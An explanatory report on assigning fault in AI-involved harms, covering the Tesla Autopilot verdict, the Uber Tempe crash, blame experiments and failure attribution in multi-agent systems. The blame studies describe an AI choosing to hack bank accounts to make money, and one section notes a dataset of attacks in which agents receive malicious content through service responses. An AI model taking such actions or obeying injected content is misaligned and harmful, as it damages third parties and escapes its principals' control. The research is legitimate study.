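McGee's 67% comes to $86.4 million. McGee was not a defendant at the trial, and Tesla does not have to pay that share.

The jury awarded the $200 million to punish Tesla, so it did not divide that sum by fault. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury instructions on gross negligence required conduct reckless enough to show a "conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's safety.

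Tesla's 33% share of the fault could still reduce the punitive award. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages it owes, or about $128 million, which would bring the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs wanted to base the limit on all the compensatory damages, which would raise it to $387 million and leave the award unchanged. Michigan Public (2025) describes the limit as part of a pre-trial agreement, whereas Tesla's motion relies on state law. If the limit applies as Tesla argues, each percentage point of fault costs the company $1.29 million in compensatory damages and another $3.87 million in punitive damages.

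Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit.

Several groups supported Tesla in July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features, because careless drivers might misuse them. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The appeal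 was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case.

### Why 33% is not a causal share

Stage substitution would give a different answer from the jury's. An attentive driver would almost certainly have prevented the crash, so replacing McGee removes all of it. Let p be the probability that a better-designed car would have prevented the crash with McGee behaving in the same way. The Shapley formula for two stages then gives:

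Tesla's share = ½ × (p + 1 − 1) = p / 2

If p were 66%, Tesla's share would be 33%, but nothing suggests that the jurors estimated such a probability. The formula would also restrict them in a way the law does not. A court requires causation to be more likely than not, so p would have to be above 50% before Tesla owed anything, and its share would then always be between 25% and 50%. A jury can choose 5% for a small fault that clearly contributed to a death, or 90% for a very serious one.

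Fault also depends on facts that don't affect the causal calculation. Suppose Tesla's engineers had predicted this crash in writing and managers had ignored them. The car, the driver and p would be the same, but jurors could reasonably assign Tesla a larger percentage of the fault because it knew about the danger.

The comparison is especially awkward here because the design claim did not require proof that Tesla was careless. Florida courts judge a design by whether it is as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The jury therefore had to compare a product's defect with a driver's negligence, which have no common unit of measurement.

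Tesla argued that McGee's share should be 100%, or at least much closer to 100% than to the jury's 67%. No measurement could show that 67% is correct and 80% is not. A judge can ask only whether the evidence reasonably supports the jury's figure.

### Who answered for the death in Tempe

An earlier crash had a very different legal result. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as a safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

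The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not decide legal liability. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car first detected Herzberg |
| Next 4 seconds | The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path |
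| 1.2 seconds | It recognised the danger, but a built-in delay prevented braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the wheel |

Uber had added the delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was running. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one.

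The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

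A county prosecutor decided in 2019 there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury had to assign Uber a percentage of the fault. The Florida plaintiffs also had less to prove than a prosecutor, who must establish a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

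### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish anticipated this kind of result in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which argues that people may wrongly blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for which operators received much of the blame although the control room had given them misleading information.

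The Tempe prosecution fits part of this description. Uber chose the software, the delay, the size of the crew and to disable automatic braking, but only the operator, Vasquez, faced charges. The job also required watching software that usually worked, which makes it hard to stay alert. However, Vasquez could see the road and brake at any time. It was right to blame Vasquez for looking at a phone, but that does not fully explain the crash.

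McGee fits the description less well because he chose the speed, kept pressing the accelerator and could have stopped the car if he had looked up in time. The jury assigned most of the fault to him and a third to Tesla, but Tesla had to pay far more than a third of the losses. The verdict is evidence against a strong version of Elish's claim, that the person nearest the machine always shields the company.

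Neither crash shows how often operators take too much blame. Many similar lawsuits against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial, and California juries found for the company in two Autopilot trials in 2023, so the Florida verdict may be unusual. Experiments can test the idea more directly by keeping the harm the same and changing only the AI's role.

### Jurors and a missed diagnosis

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 people to read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that an AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

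| Missed finding | No AI | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had missed it, they were not clearly less likely to blame the radiologist than when no AI was used, since those differences could easily be due to chance. This supports Elish's concern, because a radiologist could face more legal risk when the AI is right without getting much of an excuse when it is wrong.

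Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who has seen a correct warning has more information than one who hasn't. But as with hospital drug alerts, the value of the warning depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Other participants in the study also learned the AI's error rates, which tended to help the radiologist, so a defence lawyer would have good reason to present them.

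The participants read a short description and did not deliberate with other jurors or hear experts argue. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's answer can change how people first judge the same miss, but weaker evidence of how much it would change a verdict.

### When the AI chooses the method

People do not always blame the human more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with 50 to about 160 participants each. In the basic story, a person tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the person and the AI each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

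The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who decided what | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the human more when the AI followed orders, and the AI more when it chose the harmful method. This goes against a general tendency to blame the human. The finding may help explain why carmakers and plaintiffs describe the same system so differently. Tesla presented Autopilot as a tool under the driver's control, while the plaintiffs emphasised how much drivers expected it to do.

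Participants still blamed humans more than AIs for the same act. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. The person's average blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. In Nyilasy and colleagues' bank-loan experiments, too, people held a human more responsible when the partner was an AI.

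The fourth study added the AI's developer. When the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway, participants gave the developer ratings of about 78 for both cause and blame. Adding a developer lowered the ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI. A company may therefore benefit from persuading a court to look only at the driver and the car, and not at its own decisions.

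The number of parts in the story also affected the ratings. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the human had asked only for money, the human's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the human had done nothing different. Participants did not have to make the ratings add up to 100, so adding a component did not force the human's rating down. An investigator who splits the software into more stages could therefore lower the blame people assign to its user without finding any new facts about the crash.

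These ratings do not estimate legal liability. A court cannot order an AI to pay damages, so fault that people assign to the software can lead to compensation only if a person or company is held responsible for it. The stories also described deliberate hacking, which is quite different from a driver failing to look at the road.

### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses some of the difficulties the Florida plaintiffs faced. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several situations.

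A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. In a dispute like the one over McGee's car, a company that did not produce the crash data after such an order would have to prove that the car was not defective.

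The directive also requires a court to presume causation when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A broader rule applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume whichever the claimant could not otherwise prove. This rule might help a claimant whose expert could not tell which of several linked braking systems had failed. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the crash would have happened even with a safer design.

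These presumptions determine who loses when the evidence is incomplete. They do not measure how much a stage contributed, so a court could correctly presume causation even when the defect made no difference.

The directive also differs from Florida law on third-party fault. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage, though it can be reduced if the victim was at fault. If a court applied that rule to the Florida jury's findings, Tesla would owe the victims the full $129 million in compensatory damages instead of $42.6 million. Tesla could then try to recover part of the money from McGee under national law, where his 67% share of the fault would matter.

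Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill, which then needed parliamentary approval. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they could not replace that law.

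The new rules cover only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A European hit by a 2019 Model S in 2027 would still have to rely on the older rules, which require the victim to prove the defect and the causal link without these presumptions.

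## Finding the failed step in a team of AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a language model works towards a goal by searching the web, running code or sending messages to other agents. When agents fail at a job, investigators can often rerun it, whereas nobody can repeat the crash in Key Largo with a more attentive driver or a different car. A team of agents also leaves a detailed log. Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from that log, the agent and the step that caused the failure.

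### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the failed step. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts labelled 184 failures by hand and were unsure about some of them.

The labels use a counterfactual definition. Let Z be 1 if a job fails and 0 if it succeeds. A step is a decisive error if:

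Z(job as it ran) = 1 and Z(job with only that step corrected) = 0

If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

Suppose a search agent copies the wrong year's revenue at step 3, an analyst agent calculates growth from it at step 5, and a checking agent approves the result at step 8. Either a correct figure at step 3 or a rejection at step 8 would have prevented the failure. The definition assigns the failure to step 3, even if the checking agent's only task was to compare figures with their source. The tally in the insurance example treated the 40 shared errors the same way.

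Under this definition, a failure can also have no decisive error. If the search agent copied the wrong figure and the analyst also used the wrong formula, correcting either step alone would still give a wrong answer.

Sometimes no agent is at fault. Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that a coding agent can fail a task because the instructions are ambiguous, the test is unreliable or the software environment is broken. A method that must name an agent would blame one for these failures too.

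### Judging from the log

Zhang and colleagues had language models read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the log to locate the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Those scores are now out of date, but finding the step is still hard. *ReCast* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on Who&When and a later dataset, TraceElephant. Reading one step at a time, the models found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better.

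Specialised methods have made more progress. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on failures with known causes, that beat the much larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that traces how an error spreads through the log. This method found the right step more often than the methods it was compared with on both parts of Who&When, but every method was still much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent responsible.

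Training such a model usually requires many failed runs with the faulty step marked, which is expensive. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids this by learning from failed runs without marked steps. *Who&When Pro* instead creates failures on purpose by replaying the start of a successful job exactly and then injecting one error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known.

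High scores on injected errors can be misleading, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that reveal the answer. It also examined AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with ones agents made on their own. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on this dataset, but only because it did better on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have put one of them ahead.

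*BLADE* (2026) used a stricter test. It removed data that revealed where the injected errors were and did not show the models the correct answer to the original task. Withholding the answer makes the test closer to a real investigation, since a company that already had the answer would seldom need the agents.

### Rerunning the job with one step changed

A log records what happened before a failure but not what would have prevented it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) illustrates the problem with a dataset of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack succeeded, the agent had received the malicious content through a response from an outside service. That figure mostly reflects the dataset's design, because its designers used such responses to deliver the attack in 84.6% of the tasks. It is therefore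 little evidence that these responses are especially dangerous.

Several recent methods therefore test a suspected cause by changing it and continuing the job. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe how they differ:

- DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes from there.
- REFLECT adds a message that repairs the suspected error. As controls, it also tries an irrelevant message and a repair at the wrong step.
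- CausalFlow replaces a step and runs the later ones again where it can, but otherwise predicts what they would have been.
- TraceElephant changes the input to the suspected step and observes only three further steps.

One successful rerun is weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure, because language models can act differently each time. Suppose a failed job succeeds in 30 of 100 reruns from step 6 without any correction, and in 70 of 100 with step 6 corrected. The correction raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. An investigator who reran the job only once, with the correction, might credit the correction for a success that was due to luck.

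*Causal Agent Replay* measures such changes in probability. It samples a new version of the chosen step from the same agent, runs the job from there many times and compares the outcomes. It can also use Shapley values when steps interact. So far, its author has tested the method only on two artificial models with known causes.

The rerun must also start from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 situations with a tool that sometimes failed at random. They saved the state of the program, restored it five times and continued with a fixed set of actions. The five restored runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when the tool failed 5% of the time and in 20 when it failed 20%. The saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every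 restored run matched the original.

Comparing restored runs only with one another would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurements comparing restored runs with the original run for any of the methods they reviewed. It is unclear how much this affects those methods' results. The mismatches in the 24 situations never changed the final grade, and the test did not use a language model.

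Some errors also change things outside the conversation. If an agent deletes a file at step 4, correcting the log at step 9 does not restore the file, so the rerun has to start before the deletion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when each started from the program left by earlier repairs. An agent that fails at the tenth bug may therefore have started with a program that it or another agent had already damaged.

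### Correcting one part of an agent's memory at a time

Investigators can also correct one type of step across many jobs. Zhu, Ro and colleagues did this for AI assistants that remember facts across dozens of conversations (*Your Agents Are Aging Too*, 2026). These assistants write information to memory, retrieve what seems relevant to a question, and use it to answer. A wrong answer can come from any of these stages.

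Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. The accuracy figures here are invented:

| Condition | What the assistant receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Whatever it retrieves from its own memory | 60% |
| A2 | Everything relevant in its own memory | 75% |
| A3 | The relevant passages from the original conversations | 95% |

The second condition corrects retrieval, and the third corrects writing as well. In both, the assistant also receives similar facts that it could confuse with the right one, such as a friend's membership number alongside the user's. The equations are:

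retrieval error = A2 − A1 = 15 points

writing error = A3 − A2 = 20 points

use error = 100% − A3 = 5 points

When we add these up, A2 and A3 cancel, which leaves 100% − A1, the total error of 40 points. This method is stage substitution, but we keep each correction in place when we add the next. It therefore cannot count an error twice, as separate substitutions can.

A fourth condition, A4, supplies only the passages that contain the right answer. It divides the use error into two parts. A4 − A3 is the error from confusing the answer with similar facts, and 100% − A4 is the error from failing to use the right passage even when it is supplied without the others.

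The method assumes that a correction never lowers accuracy:

A1 ≤ A2 ≤ A3 ≤ A4

If this is false, the parts still add up to the total error, but they no longer make sense as shares of it. Suppose perfect retrieval brings up so many similar facts that accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. The retrieval error is then −5 points, the writing error is 40 and the use error is still 5. Writing appears to account for the entire 40-point error, even though use also adds to it. As with the photo captions, a later stage can do worse with better input. Zhu and colleagues report a clearly negative result as an anomaly rather than as the size of a stage's error.

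The division also depends on the order of the corrections. Suppose correcting the memory's contents first, while the assistant still did its own retrieval, raised accuracy from 60% to only 70%. Writing would then account for 10 points and retrieval for 25, instead of 20 and 15. Zhu and colleagues did not run this condition, and they treat their results as a guide to which stage to repair, not as an exact division of causes.

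Their figures for use error are also low because the assistant receives a short, clean set of passages. After 50 conversations, use error was at most 3% for the six memory systems they compared on this point. When they mixed the same passages into the assistant's actual context, the error rose to 8–20% for the five systems that extract or rewrite information. Under the three equations, mistakes caused by the other material in that context count as retrieval or writing errors.

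One question shows why it helps to separate the stages. A user said that their budget app worked with ZephyrBank, and later mentioned that a service used by someone called Alex worked with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's own app, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Correcting retrieval fixed three of them, including one that had found both bank names but not the passages that showed which bank worked with the user's app. Better search would not have helped the other three, which needed the original passages because their memories had lost the link between ZephyrBank and the user's app.

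Changing the underlying model gave similar evidence, since a stronger model helped much more when it wrote its own notes than when the system searched the raw conversations. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-6 Luna raised accuracy on factual questions after 50 conversations from 19% to 87% in the system with notes, and from 58% to 62% in the system that searched the raw conversations.

### Assigning an error to the first failed check

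A cheaper method is to check the stages in order and assign each error to the first one that failed. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianBench*, used this rule on AI models that judge whether a household instruction is safe. For example, a model sees a picture of a living room and has to decide whether to light a candle and put it on the windowsill, near the curtains. The models explained their answers, and another AI checked 19,136 wrong ones:

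1. Did the explanation mention the critical object, such as the curtains?
2. Did it apply the right safety rule?
3. Did the verdict follow from the explanation?

Lu and colleagues assigned 76.1% of the errors to the first check, 21.6% to the second and 1.3% to the third. The remaining 1.0% passed all three.

The shares add up to 100% because each error counts only once, but they depend on the order of the checks. Take 100 invented errors, some of which fail two checks:

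| Failed checks | Errors | Order: object, rule, verdict | Order: verdict, rule, object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 40 | Object | Object |
| Object and rule | 30 | Object | Rule |
| Rule only | 15 | Rule | Rule |
| Object and verdict | 5 | Object | Verdict |
| Verdict only | 10 | Verdict | Verdict |
| **Total** | **100** | **Object 75, rule 15, verdict 10** | **Object 40, rule 45, verdict 15** |

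The real data show the same effect. The checking AI applied all three tests to every error and found an inconsistent verdict in 6.9% of the errors. If Lu and colleagues had checked the verdict first, they would have attributed 6.9% of the errors to it instead of 1.3%.

There can be good reasons to check for errors in a particular order. A model that overlooks the curtains can hardly apply the right fire-safety rule to them, so it makes sense to check for missed objects first. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also orders its checks, which cover features that researchers extract from a language model and the explanations written for them. It first looks for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, because examining each feature separately would not reveal the split.

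But even if the order is sensible, repairing the first failure might not correct the answer. A model that detected the curtains might still apply the wrong rule. Lu and colleagues therefore describe their categories as evidence about the explanations, not as tests of what caused the errors. To find the cause, researchers would have to tell the model about the curtains and ask again, much as Zhu and colleagues supplied the missing passages.

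### A player with two AI advisers

A person in charge of several agents also has to work out what went wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many of the player's five aircraft should defend their own carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Each person played six games of up to seven minutes, made a decision every minute, and saw a final score after each game.

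Sending defenders out late and gradually was associated with higher scores, while the timing of attacks seemed to matter less. After a bad game, players who kept the same overall strategy often delayed their attacks in the next game instead of changing their defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often misidentified which decision had caused the loss and so corrected the wrong one.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Parakh and Feigh asked players about the advisers' mistakes but did not analyse the answers, so they inferred the players' beliefs from their play. A player might delay an attack to keep aircraft for defence, without thinking that the attack had caused the loss.

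The main statistical test also does not appear to measure how often players changed their timing. The published figures match a comparison of outcomes in just 27 games. Things went badly in 11 of the 15 games with an early attack, compared with 2 of the 12 with a late attack. On these numbers, delaying the next attack looks like a reasonable response to a loss. Differences in the games' difficulty could also explain the gap, but the test does not show that players were correcting the wrong decision.

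Parakh and Feigh acknowledge other limits. The "best" defence scored highest in these games but was not proven to be optimal. They also judged players' choices against advice that the AIs had given in games without a human. Once a player made a different choice, the game and the advice changed, so many players never saw the sequence of advice used to judge them.

The study also had only 26 participants, all video-game players aged 18 to 39, in groups of five to eight across four versions of the experiment. It therefore cannot show how often commanders or managers would make the same mistake. A larger study could replay each lost game many times, changing only the defence in some replays and only the attack in others, and compare the results with what the player thought had gone wrong.
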